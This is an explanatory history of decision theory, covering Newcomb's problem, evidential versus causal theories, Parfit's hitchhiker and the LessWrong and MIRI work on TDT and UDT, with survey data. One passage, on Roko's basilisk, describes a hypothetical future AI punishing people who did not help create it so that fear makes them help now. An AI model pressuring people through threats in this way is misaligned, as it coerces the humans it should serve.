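# How decision theory moved from academic philosophy into AI safety forums

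## What had philosophers made of Newcomb's problem?

Decision theory is the study of how people and other agents should choose when the results of their choices are uncertain. Its central rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate this, one gives each possible outcome of an act a number for how good it is (its utility), multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. Since 1969 philosophers have disagreed about which probability to use in this calculation, and much of their argument has been over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes of money.

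From about 2008, writers on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took up Newcomb's problem because they wanted to know how an AI should make decisions. They went on to build their own decision theories, which are hard to follow without knowing the earlier academic debate.

### Two boxes and a predictor

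William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it, as Wolpert and Benford (2010) report in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, which he later called "the most consequential party I have attended" (quoted in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Nozick discussed the problem in his dissertation and then in a 1969 paper, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

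In Newcomb's problem, a being with a superb record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the second. The being puts the million in the second box if it predicts that you will take only that box. It leaves the box empty if it predicts that you will take both or base your choice on a random event. You choose after the being has filled the box or left it empty, and you know all of this.

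Later versions usually make the $1,000 box transparent and the other one opaque, as Schmidtz and Wright do in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008). Some also state the predictor's accuracy as a percentage, whereas Nozick wrote of having "enormous confidence" in the being. Taking only the opaque box is now called "one-boxing", and taking both is called "two-boxing".

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
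|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick found two good arguments with opposite conclusions, and he restated both in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a Gardner column in *Scientific American*. The expected-utility argument is that you should take one box, because the being has almost certainly foreseen your choice, so you will almost certainly leave with a million dollars if you take one box and $1,000 if you take both. The dominance argument is that you should take both, because the million is already in the box or it isn't. If it is there, taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and if it isn't, you get $1,000 instead of nothing. One act dominates another when it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some, and hardly anyone wants to defend choosing a dominated act.

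Nozick tried the problem on many people and reported that nearly all of them found the answer obvious, but that they "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem". Newcomb would have taken one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Nozick leaned towards taking both.

An obvious way out is to suppose that dominance reasoning is legitimate only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he should not study. He forgets that studying changes his chances. In Newcomb's problem, too, the states are not independent of the acts, since a full box is far more probable given that you take one box than given that you take both.

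Nozick considered this answer in his original paper and rejected it because of a case about an inherited disease. A man does not know which of two men, S or T, was his father. S carried a gene that causes both a painful death in one's thirties and a bent for scholarship, and T did not. The man would rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, though not enormously so. He reasons that choosing the academic life would be a sign that he has the gene, so he takes up baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the man's choice is evidence about who his father was but has no effect on it. He concluded that dominance reasoning is ruled out when the act influences the state, as studying influences an exam result, but not when the link is merely statistical.

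He was careful about how much this proved. He wrote that someone who uses a clear case to settle an unclear one must also explain why the unclear case is less clear, and that this explanation must not itself be a reason for deciding the two cases differently.

### Good news and good effects

Nozick's two arguments depend on different readings of the phrase "the probability of a state if I do this act", and philosophers developed each reading into a theory.

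Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability, as Richard Jeffrey had done in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Here the Sᵢ are the possible states of the world, P(Sᵢ | A) is the probability of state Sᵢ given that you do A, and U(A & Sᵢ) is the utility of doing A in that state. The best act by this formula is the one you would be happiest to learn you had done.

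Causal decision theory (CDT) puts a different probability in the same place. Robert Stalnaker suggested it in a 1972 letter to his fellow philosopher David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published the idea in 1978:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A □→ Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

The arrow stands for a counterfactual conditional: "if I were to do A, then Sᵢ would obtain". The idea, as Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, is that the probability of such a conditional reflects what the act would cause. Your choice in Newcomb's problem has no effect on a prediction already made, so "if I were to take one box, the million would be there" and "if I were to take both, the million would be there" have the same probability, which is the probability that the million is there.

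The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow summarizes the contrast by saying that under CDT you should improve the world you find yourself in, while under EDT you should give yourself good news about it.

The numbers show how far apart this leaves them. Take a predictor who is right 99% of the time, as in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb's Problem* (2019), and let utility be proportional to money. Under EDT:

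- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Under CDT the calculation needs only p, your probability that the million is in the box:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. A causal decision theorist who is sure they will two-box should put p at about 1%, and so expects to leave with about $11,000, as an evidential theorist would predict. They still two-box because they think one-boxing, with p at about 1%, would be worth only $10,000.

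The disagreement arises even when the predictor is barely better than chance. If the predictor has the same accuracy, a, for one-boxers and two-boxers, EDT favours one-boxing whenever a × $1,000,000 exceeds a × $1,000 + (1 − a) × $1,001,000, which holds for any accuracy above 50.05%. Some philosophers think that a perfect predictor makes one-boxing plainly right, because the choice is then between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Howard Sobel and other causal theorists disagree, because they hold that even then the person who takes the million could have had $1,000 more.

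Wolpert and Benford deny that two principles are in conflict here, arguing that one-boxers and two-boxers have different games in mind. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor fixes how the prediction depends on your choice, and you fix the probability of each choice. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor fixes the probability of each prediction, and you choose independently of it. Nobody can play both games at once, and once the game is specified, ordinary expected utility gives a single answer. Wolpert and Benford are right that the two sides' assumptions about what is free to vary cannot all hold together. But in the usual story the prediction is over before you choose, and separating the two games doesn't settle what a person should do given that fact, which is what philosophers have mostly wanted to know.

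### How CDT won over the specialists

Before Gibbard and Harper, a two-boxer seemed to have to give up expected utility in favour of dominance. They resolved this conflict by calculating expected utility with causal probabilities, so that maximizing it also means taking both boxes. They distinguished an act's *value*, V, which measures how welcome the news of it would be, from its *utility*, U, which measures how well it would serve the agent's ends, and argued that agents should maximize U.

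Lewis gave his own version in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). It does without probabilities of conditionals and uses what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis is a complete account of how the things you care about do and don't depend causally on what you do now. With Kᵢ for each such hypothesis, the formula is

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ & A)

The two hypotheses that matter in Newcomb's problem are that the million is there whichever act you choose and that it is absent whichever act you choose. Neither probability is conditional on the act, so two-boxing again has the higher expected utility. Brian Skyrms and Sobel also had versions of CDT. Lewis thought all the versions were more alike than they appeared, and they do recommend the same acts in the standard cases. Brad Armendt, who set out to give CDT a mathematical foundation, introduced it as "philosophically the most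 adequate rational decision theory now available".

Newcomb's problem probably could not have brought this about alone, because it splits people so evenly. The medical cases probably contributed more. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), a doctoral dissertation, lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to theories like Jeffrey's. Reuben Stern calls his version "Big Tobacco's Dream". Later writers most often call the problem the smoking lesion.

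Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, and that smokers get cancer more often only because a lesion or gene both causes cancer and makes people likely to smoke. You would enjoy smoking. You already have the lesion or you don't, and either way you are better off smoking, so CDT recommends it. But smoking is evidence that you have the lesion, and if the statistical link is strong enough, EDT recommends that you abstain. If the pleasure is worth $1,000 and freedom from cancer is worth $1 million, the payoff table is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Most people find abstaining absurd here. Causal theorists call it "managing the news", because the person gives up something good to get a reassuring sign. *Newcomb's problem*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame, uses the example of a disease that makes people lose weight, and a worried person who overeats to look less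 like a sufferer. In the causal theorists' view, the one-boxer similarly treats a symptom of the full box as if it were a cause.

Evidential theorists reply that if the lesion works by making people want to smoke, someone who notices the desire already has evidence of the lesion. Smoking then adds no further evidence, so EDT can permit it. The counterexample works only if the lesion affects the choice without showing up in the person's desires, and does so even in people who reason as evidential theorists do. Nozick had noticed this difficulty in his own example, and admitted that he did not see how to fill in those details coherently.

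EDT also retained some appeal. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that an act's expected utility under EDT is how desirable the act is. Defenders of CDT have to accept that rational people sometimes choose an act when a more desirable one is available, which seems odd on its face.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The most common complaint against CDT is that one-boxers predictably leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, when the point of the game is to get money. Terry Horgan and Paul Horwich are among the philosophers who have defended one-boxing, and the main reason its defenders give is its better results. Lewis named the objection in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981): if you two-boxers are so smart, why aren't you rich?

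Lewis answered that two-boxers never had the chance to take the million, because it was not there when they chose. "The riches were reserved for the irrational", he wrote. He took from Gibbard and Harper the moral that a good enough predictor who wants to reward irrational behaviour will succeed. He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" it, since the reward comes before the act and the act does not cause it.

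One of Gardner's readers, the economist William Bamberger, had already made a related point in a letter about the column. The one-boxer compares the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, but these groups face different boxes. A player needs to compare the two choices available with the boxes actually on the table.

Gibbard and Harper also described a case in which evidential theorists do no better than causal theorists. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* includes it in a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer. The players see what is in the second box before they decide whether to take the extra thousand. EDT and CDT then agree that you should take it, because your choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box. But a predictor can still fill the box only for people who would leave the thousand, and those people end up much richer. If riches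 prove rationality, EDT fails the test too. This is an effective reply to a defender of EDT, but not to someone who would leave the thousand even after seeing the million.

Lewis did not claim to have won the debate. He asked whether both sides must at least agree that a predictor could arrange for rational people to be poor, whatever rationality turns out to be, and he concluded that one-boxers need not agree. He imagined a predictor who changes sides and announces that he will now leave a million if and only if he foresees the choice that is irrational *by EDT's standard*. The argument depends on which choice that is.

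Suppose the predictor announces a plan to leave the million only for people who will choose irrationally by EDT's standard. If one-boxing is the irrational choice, one-boxers can expect the million and two-boxers cannot, which makes one-boxing rational by that standard. If two-boxing is the irrational choice, two-boxers can expect the million plus the thousand, which makes two-boxing rational. If the choices are tied, neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million and two-boxing is $1,000 better, which means they are not tied. The announcement contradicts itself in every case. A predictor can therefore reward what EDT counts as irrational only by surprise, and Newcomb's problem involves no surprise. One-boxers can keep treating the money as proof that their choice is rational, and two-boxers can keep denying it, without either side contradicting itself. Lewis called this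 a standoff. In *Richness and Rationality* (2018), Adam Bales similarly concluded that the argument from riches does not decide between the theories.

### A dilemma against a twin

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, tried to answer the objection that Newcomb's problem is too strange to matter. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who cannot communicate each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

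Lewis restated the prisoner's dilemma so that each prisoner may take or leave a box holding a visible $1,000, and each gets $1 million if and only if the other leaves the thousand. A prisoner's own choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million. Newcomb's problem is exactly like this except that the player's million depends on a prediction that he will leave his thousand. Lewis observed that one way to predict the player's choice is to build a replica of him, put it in a replica of his situation and watch what it does. The replica could be a pattern of bits in a computer, or even beads on an abacus, but the most readily available one is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner. Even a rather poor replica will do, because evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends leaving the thousand as long as the prediction is a little over 50% reliable.

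In the version of the prisoner's dilemma that recurs most often, which Nozick had already described, the prisoners are twins who think alike. If I cooperate, my twin almost certainly does too, so EDT recommends cooperating. But my cooperation does not cause my twin's, so CDT recommends defecting. Lewis accepted this and would "rat" on his partner however sure he was that they would decide alike. Many readers find that harder to accept than two-boxing, since two causal decision theorists who know they are twins will both defect even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Lewis himself argued that two-boxing and defecting are either both right or both wrong, and that prisoner's dilemmas are common in real life.

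In all these cases, your choice is correlated with something that matters to you but that you cannot influence. Writers often call them Newcomblike problems.

### The stranded driver and the rational pill

The remaining case comes from moral philosophy and at first had nothing to do with EDT or CDT. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examined what he called the Self-interest Theory, which holds that it is irrational to do what you believe will be worse for you. In his example, your car breaks down at midnight in a desert, and the only other driver stops. You promise him a large reward if he takes you home, where your money is. But you cannot lie convincingly, and you never do what you believe will be worse for you. Paying once you are home would be worse for you, so you know that you won't pay. The driver can see this, and he drives on. If you were someone who kept promises even at a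 cost to yourself, he would have taken you home, and you would have thought the reward worth paying.

Parfit thought that you could not simply decide, while still in the desert, to pay later. If you know that you never act against your own interest, you know that you will not pay when the time comes, and nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. If you can make the decision, you do not quite fit the story, which assumes someone who never acts against their own interest.

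This has become "Parfit's hitchhiker". In the higher-stakes version that circulates on the forums, which Academian and Heighn quote in *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is dying of thirst and the driver is an expert at reading faces. Either version is a problem for both EDT and CDT. Under both, the traveller should not pay once safe, because the ride is over and paying neither causes anything good nor brings good news about whether the driver will stop.

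Parfit separated the question of which acts are rational from the question of which dispositions it is rational to acquire or keep. Under the Self-interest Theory, he argued, the traveller should become trustworthy beforehand if at all possible, because a trustworthy person's life will go better, but the later act of paying is still irrational. These claims are consistent, and the theory does not fail by its own standard when someone who could have changed stays purely self-interested and gets stranded. Parfit compared the theory to a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate and is not to blame if the patient refuses and dies.

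Parfit's most vivid example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit argued that it is rational for the man to take the drug, but that what he does under its influence is still irrational, even if it is useful. He called this "rational irrationality". David Gauthier rejected this separation of acts from dispositions, and Parfit was still defending it against him in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001).

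Causal decision theorists could use the same distinction for the boxes. Most of them grant that if you learn about the predictor early enough, you should turn yourself into a one-boxer, by habit, by a binding promise or by any other means that will influence the prediction. Precommitment means binding yourself in advance to an act you might not want to do when the time comes, and CDT favors it whenever it causes good results. In the 1970s, some of Gardner's readers had already said that they would resolve to take one box if the predictor had yet to examine them, and a few hoped to change their minds at the last moment and take both. Nozick remarked that they were underestimating the predictor.

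Philosophers on both sides generally took the question to be what you should do once the being has made its prediction and the boxes are in front of you, even if you did not prepare, or tried and failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes CDT's answer as a claim about conditional rationality. CDT evaluates the act taking your present circumstances as given, including any mistakes that led to them. Causal theorists hold that two-boxing is rational for the person who now has to choose, even if an ideally prepared person would not do it. Evidential theorists reply that this same person should take one box.

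## How did the problem reach LessWrong, and why did people worried about AI care?

Eliezer Yudkowsky approached Newcomb's problem as a question about what kind of machine to build, while most philosophers who wrote about it asked what a person should do once the boxes are on the table. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) in 2000. He worried that an AI able to rewrite its own program might become far more capable than people while pursuing aims that nobody intended. To make such a machine safe, its builders would have to know how it will make decisions after it has rewritten itself.

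### From *Scientific American* to the mailing lists

By then the problem had been circulating outside philosophy for decades. Martin Gardner described it in his *Scientific American* column in 1973. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, a recent paper, reports that 652 of his readers sent in their choices and about 74% would take one box.

Some of the ideas behind the forum theories came from mailing lists and had little to do with Newcomb's problem. One list, everything-list, discussed the hypothesis that all possible universes exist. In January 1999 the computer engineer Wei Dai posted a proposal there about how to weigh the different observers one might turn out to be. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* treats it as a likely forerunner of the updateless decision theory (UDT) that Dai proposed ten years later. In July 2002 the cryptographer Hal Finney made suggestions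 in a mailing-list thread about probability. Dai later said they came "pretty close" to some of the ideas behind Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). In March 2006 Dai sent everything-list an email headed "proper behavior for a mathematical substructure", which he later called a "proto-UDT". The heading makes sense if every mathematical structure physically exists, because a person is then part of such a structure, and asking how to act means asking how that part should behave.

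Yudkowsky had his own mailing list, SL4, for people who wanted to discuss the most extreme technological futures. Many of its concerns carried over to the blogs that followed.

Gary Drescher, an AI researcher, reached the problem independently. In *Good and Real* (2006) he defended one-boxing, even in a version where both boxes are transparent, and he later joined the discussions on LessWrong. In May 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about his conversations with Joshua Von Korff, who had devised a procedure that takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion. As philosophers usually present the two cases, EDT gives only the first answer and CDT only the second. Forum writers wanted one theory that gives both answers.

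In his blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a causal argument for taking one box. He pointed out that you could base your choice on anything in your head, such as whether the letters in some phrases from a childhood memory add up to an odd number. A predictor who reliably foresees your choice must therefore be able to foresee everything else about you, and Aaronson counts anything that can do that as a copy of you. While you are deciding, you cannot tell whether you are the person at the table or the copy in the predictor's simulation. If you are the copy, your choice determines whether the box gets filled.

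A commenter called Wolfgang replied that the predictor may need to model only a small part of your brain. Wolfgang added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could just check whether you had read it and agreed. This seems right to careful readers of Nozick's original story, which requires the predictor to have a good track record but not to run a simulation.

The economist Robin Hanson commented that the puzzle was a standard case of what game theorists call time-inconsistency. Taking both boxes is better once you are in front of them, but just before the predictor gathers its last data on you, it is better to be someone who will take only one.

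### "Rational agents should WIN"

Yudkowsky published *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* on 31 January 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson. In his version, the predictor is "Omega", a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right in 100 out of 100 predictions. The post became the usual starting point for the forum debate.

Yudkowsky started from the view, which causal decision theorists accept, that you should precommit to taking one box if you can do so before Omega examines you. People find this hard, but an AI with access to its own source code can do it easily by replacing whatever part of its program would take both boxes. So an AI built to take both boxes will rewrite itself to take only one if it considers in advance that it might meet Omega.

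If the AI instead expected to face some Newcomblike problem but did not know which, it would have to give itself a disposition that generally earns high rewards on such problems. Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could specify that disposition formally. He said that he could, but that the write-up was turning into a small book and he had a more important book to write.

He left the lesson for AI builders mostly implicit. If a machine that starts with CDT will discard it, the builder needs to know what the machine will adopt instead, and might as well work out which disposition does best and build that in from the start.

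However, this argument does not show that an agent that follows CDT would become a one-boxer in every case. Such an agent rewrites itself only for the effects the rewriting will have. If Omega based its prediction on a scan from last week, rewriting the program today cannot change what is in the box, so the agent has no causal reason to become a one-boxer for that case. It would take one box against predictors who examine it from now on, and both boxes against any who examined it earlier. Yudkowsky wanted a general disposition to one-box, so he needed a further argument.

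He also argued about what rationality is for, writing that "Rational agents should WIN". In his sense, an agent who cares about other people wins by making them happy, so winning need not be selfish. He thought philosophers were working in the wrong order when they settled what counts as a reasonable decision and then explained why reasonable people leave with less money. He proposed to look first at which agents leave with the most, develop a theory of those agents, and revise the idea of reasonableness to fit. He also thought a person could take just the one box without believing that the choice affects what is in it.

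Yudkowsky also described a version of the problem in which a life is at stake instead of money. Suppose your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. He thought that readers who were calm about losing an imaginary million would now wish that taking only the opaque box were the "reasonable" choice, and that they should then change their idea of what is reasonable.

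This is the old "Why ain'cha rich?" objection. Lewis had answered that the predictor reserves the riches for the irrational, but Yudkowsky denied that Omega does this. He could imagine a being that rewards people for having a certain gene, whatever they choose, or one that rewards people for picking the last option in alphabetical order, but only if they pick it for that reason. Omega is different because it pays everyone it expects to take one box, however they arrive at the decision.

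LessWrong readers later tried to turn this into a general test of which problems are fair. In the comments on Shulman's *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* (2013), one reader described an Omega that gives each agent a separate test of rationality, then offers a choice between $1 and a second prize. The second prize is $100 for agents whose test answers differ from those of the best possible decision-maker, and $2 for everyone else. The best decision-maker therefore gets $2 while a worse one gets $100, even though Omega has looked only at behaviour, not code. Another commenter replied that a fair problem must pay agents only for what they choose in that problem. Newcomb's problem passes this stricter test if a prediction of your choice counts as part of what you choose, but a causal theorist will not accept that it does.

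One-boxers do not always end up richer. In *Poor one-boxers*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines people who face a small Newcomb problem every day and also receive an ordinary payment of $100 or $1,000, depending on their earlier choice. They know today's ordinary payment and don't care about tomorrow's. On most days, followers of EDT take one box and have $200 to spend, while followers of CDT take both and have $1,010. This is a problem for evidential theorists who defend their theory by pointing to the money its followers make. It is less of a problem for Yudkowsky, who wanted whichever disposition earns the most, because in this game that is two-boxing.

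### Rachel and Irene

Yudkowsky tested his view against a long quotation from *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) by the philosopher James Joyce. In Joyce's version of the problem, a psychologist offers people $1,000, having already put $1 million into the bank account of anyone he expected to refuse. Rachel, who follows CDT, takes the $1,000 and gets nothing more, while Irene refuses it and has the $1 million.

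Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel replies that the psychologist knew she was the type to take the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type to refuse it. Rachel admits she does, but says it doesn't follow that she should have refused. In Joyce's words, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

Bamberger had made much the same point about the boxes in his letter to Gardner. Rachel envies Irene's options, which were $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while her own were nothing and $1,000.

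Yudkowsky replied that you should never end up envying someone else's mere choices, a principle he treated as part of the definition of rationality. You may envy a person's genes if Omega rewards genes. But in Rachel's case he advised, "Just do the act you envy", because he thought she lacked only Irene's choice, which was open to her too.

In effect, the two men disagree about whether the contents of Rachel's account count as a circumstance or as a consequence of how she chooses.

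One-boxers and two-boxers already disagreed about that, so the principle gives a causal theorist no independent reason to change sides. The principle also fits badly with cases where the psychologist sometimes makes mistakes. A woman who refuses the $1,000 and finds her account empty can envy Irene, even though they made the same choice.

Yudkowsky's objection to one part of Rachel's speech is stronger. Rachel reasons from being the type who takes the money, as if she had discovered this before making up her mind. But while she is still deliberating, she may not know her type, and her decision will be strong evidence about it. Joyce can drop that part of the speech and keep his conclusion, because taking the money leaves Rachel $1,000 better off whichever type she is. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not given a knockdown criticism of CDT, and that doing so would take the book or a PhD thesis.

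There is less disagreement about what an agent should do in advance. A commenter on the LessWrong post *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* points out that Joyce agrees causal decision theorists would want to modify themselves into one-boxers.

### What the forum read

Yudkowsky told readers there was a large academic literature and recommended two works. One was *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation* (1985), an anthology edited by Richmond Campbell and Lanning Sowden. He said it included "Newcomb's original essay", by which he must have meant Nozick's. The other was Marion Ledwig's PhD thesis from the University of Konstanz, which was free online and summarised the standard positions.

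Joyce's book was the third academic work that people on the forum often mentioned. One commenter recommended it to a reader who wanted to know how to represent preferences, but complained that its mathematics was needlessly hard. The fourth influence came from computer science, where Judea Pearl had developed a way of drawing causes and effects as a network and calculating what would happen if someone intervened on one part of it. Forum writers used his networks to explain what it means to say an agent "could" do something, and Yudkowsky built TDT on them.

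These choices were sensible, but they covered the dispute between EDT and CDT much better than they covered attempts to find a third position. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* names David Gauthier (1986) and Edward McClennen (1990) among the philosophers who had given reasons for one-boxing that do not depend on EDT. Yudkowsky mentioned neither in his post. Rice also lists Gauthier among the topics missing from the timeline.

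The 2008 post does not mention EDT by name, so a newcomer could easily have concluded that academic philosophy had one developed theory, which recommends taking both boxes, and that nobody had worked out a rival. Yudkowsky told readers in a later comment to search for both theories by name. But one reader who was working on related mathematics felt they already understood the problem well enough, and asked whether the philosophy contained anything technically useful.

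### A theory discussed before it was published

Yudkowsky started LessWrong in February 2009 with his Overcoming Bias posts as its first material, and most of the debate moved there. For more than a year, members discussed his theory, TDT, without a full account of it to read. Yudkowsky mentioned it in comments and described Newcomb's problem as solved, apart from some matters of mathematical representation, but he did not publish the solution because, he said, he wrote too slowly.

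In the 2008 post he had remarked that the theory would make a nice PhD thesis if someone would accept it as one. He later called this a standing offer to write a thesis on Newcomblike problems for any university that let him do so without years of classes. Readers suggested that he publish a book and use it to apply for a doctorate, or try one of the British universities that award research degrees without coursework. Another commenter told them not to bother, because people on SL4 had made the same suggestion several times without success.

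In August 2009, Wei Dai wrote in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that there seemed "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing TDT any time soon, so he had tried to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own. The result was the first version of UDT.

Dai opened by asking readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. You have your own source code, S, and a string of data, X, that contains all your memories and everything you have sensed, and you have to produce an output, Y. You can't find the answer by running S, because the question is what S should have been. Dai's version replaces the person in a philosopher's Newcomb problem, who has habits, doubts and a past, with a program that someone still has to write.

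A reader complained in the comments that people kept referring to TDT "as though it refers to something real", when the material was unpublished and outsiders could not tell what it meant. Another commenter described a problem in which two people each build an AI, the AIs play a single prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code, and each designer receives whatever their own AI earns. If it is rational for the designers to defect against each other, they should apparently program their AIs to defect too, even if that means adding an exception to an otherwise cooperative algorithm. The commenter thought such exceptions were a bad sign but was unsure what to do instead. One suggestion was that the AI should do whatever its creator would have wanted, which someone else nicknamed "pass the buck" decision theory.

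The work went quickly. Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky outlined TDT's ingredients, and the next day Drescher proposed his own variant in the comments. Dai posted a correction to UDT in February 2010, and Yudkowsky's paper on TDT finally appeared that year. But an academic who wanted to know what the forum had achieved would have had to piece it together from posts, replies and corrections to both.

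By April 2010, a group that included Drescher and Dai was doing some of the work on a private mailing list called "decision-theory-workshop". That month Drescher used the list to propose a problem about an agent that can simulate its own predictor. LessWrong readers didn't see the problem until Vladimir Slepnev posted it in May 2011. Dai described a further version of UDT on the list in 2011. According to Rice, the idea behind that version became public in a September 2013 post by Slepnev.

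Moderation also limited public discussion. In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a future AI might have a reason to punish people who had foreseen it and not helped to create it, because the expectation of punishment might make them help now. The argument relied on the idea, familiar from the forum theories, that an agent's choice can matter to people who predict it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years. Readers therefore could not work out on LessWrong where the argument went wrong, although whether an agent should give in to threats from someone who can predict it is a serious question for these theories. People discussed the argument, known as "Roko's basilisk", on other websites instead. Most other decision theory remained open to discussion on LessWrong.

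### What the polls show

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in late 2009 and describe the survey in *What do philosophers believe?* They ran a larger one in 2020, and the LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* gives its figures on Newcomb's problem. LessWrong asked its own readers the same question in 2012 and 2013.

| Group | Year | Respondents | One box | Two boxes | One-boxers among those who chose |
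|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates | 2009 | 217 | 18% | 16% | 53% |
| Philosophy faculty | 2009 | 931 | 21% | 31% | 40% |
| Decision theorists | 2009 | 31 | 26% | 61% | 30% |
| Philosophers | 2020 | 1,071 | 31% | 39% | 44% |
| Decision theorists | 2020 | 48 | 21% | 73% | 22% |
| LessWrong readers | 2012 | 1,183 | 61% | 7% | 90% |
| LessWrong readers | 2013 | 1,637 | 63% | 7% | 90% |

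The last column gives the fairest comparison, because the surveys treated undecided people differently. The 2020 figures leave out philosophers who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough, while the other figures include them. The 2020 survey also let people endorse more than one answer, so its entries in the last column are approximate. There are few decision theorists in either year, so the apparent rise in two-boxing among them could be due to a handful of people. The LessWrong figures are old but still in use. In 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a post about experiments on a Chinese language model, quoted the 2013 result in one of its test questions.

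People outside both groups have usually preferred one box, but not in every study. In a 1979 study, 17 of 19 participants took one box, and in a 1992 study by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, 26 of 40 did. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two newer experiments. In the first, 84 of 99 people took one box, but in the second, only 31 of 92 did.

The researchers had changed three things. They added a sentence saying that the predicting machine gathers its information before the show, to discourage the idea that the choice affects the past. They asked four comprehension questions instead of two, so that participants also had to consider what happens when the machine is wrong. And they recruited people through a different website. They suspect that the extra questions mattered most, since Shafir and Tversky had also tried to rule out backwards causation and still found a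 majority for one box. Both experiments excluded more than two thirds of participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, the difference is far too large to support the claim that ordinary people naturally choose one box.

The second experiment also bears on Joyce's Rachel, who takes the money but would be glad to learn that she had refused it. The researchers asked participants to imagine waking up having forgotten their choice, and to say which one they would prefer to discover. Of the 61 two-boxers, 56 hoped to learn that they had two-boxed. Rachel's distinction may be a good defence of two-boxing, but it does not seem to be why most people two-box.

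Shulman, a one-boxer himself, was uneasy that LessWrong favoured one-boxing so heavily, because support for two-boxing rises with specialisation in philosophy. Undergraduates were about evenly split in 2009, faculty leaned towards two-boxing, and decision theorists favoured it by more than two to one. He noted that nearly everything on LessWrong about decision theory either argued for one-boxing or assumed it, and that no academic decision theorists were there to argue for two-boxing. He thought more new graduate students would take one box if they read the computer science on programs that can inspect each other's code, but he doubted that this could turn a majority of almost three to one for two-boxing into a majority of nine to one for one-boxing.

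One person who replied to him had thought of Newcomb's problem as a trick for punishing CDT until they began to think about AIs that could simulate them accurately. Another had first encountered the problem outside Yudkowsky's writing and still found one-boxing obvious. This commenter thought Yudkowsky's support helped spread the view, but that LessWrong readers also seemed to be self-selecting.

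Shulman's figures contain one piece of evidence against the simplest kind of self-selection. Among philosophers, two-boxers are somewhat more likely to be atheists and to believe that the mind is physical, and both views are very common on LessWrong. If the site merely attracted people with that outlook, we would expect slightly more two-boxers there than elsewhere. But the correlation with atheism is weak, at 0.125, and the site may still attract people with some other trait associated with one-boxing, such as an interest in programming or a practical mindset.

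Selection may also partly explain the philosophers' majority, since people who find CDT convincing may be more inclined to specialise in decision theory. The writer of the 2020 post called the specialists "astonishingly wrong". In an exchange in *All of 2box!'s Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong user argued against deferring to them on the grounds that most philosophers of religion believe in God, and their agreement would not make this user a theist either.

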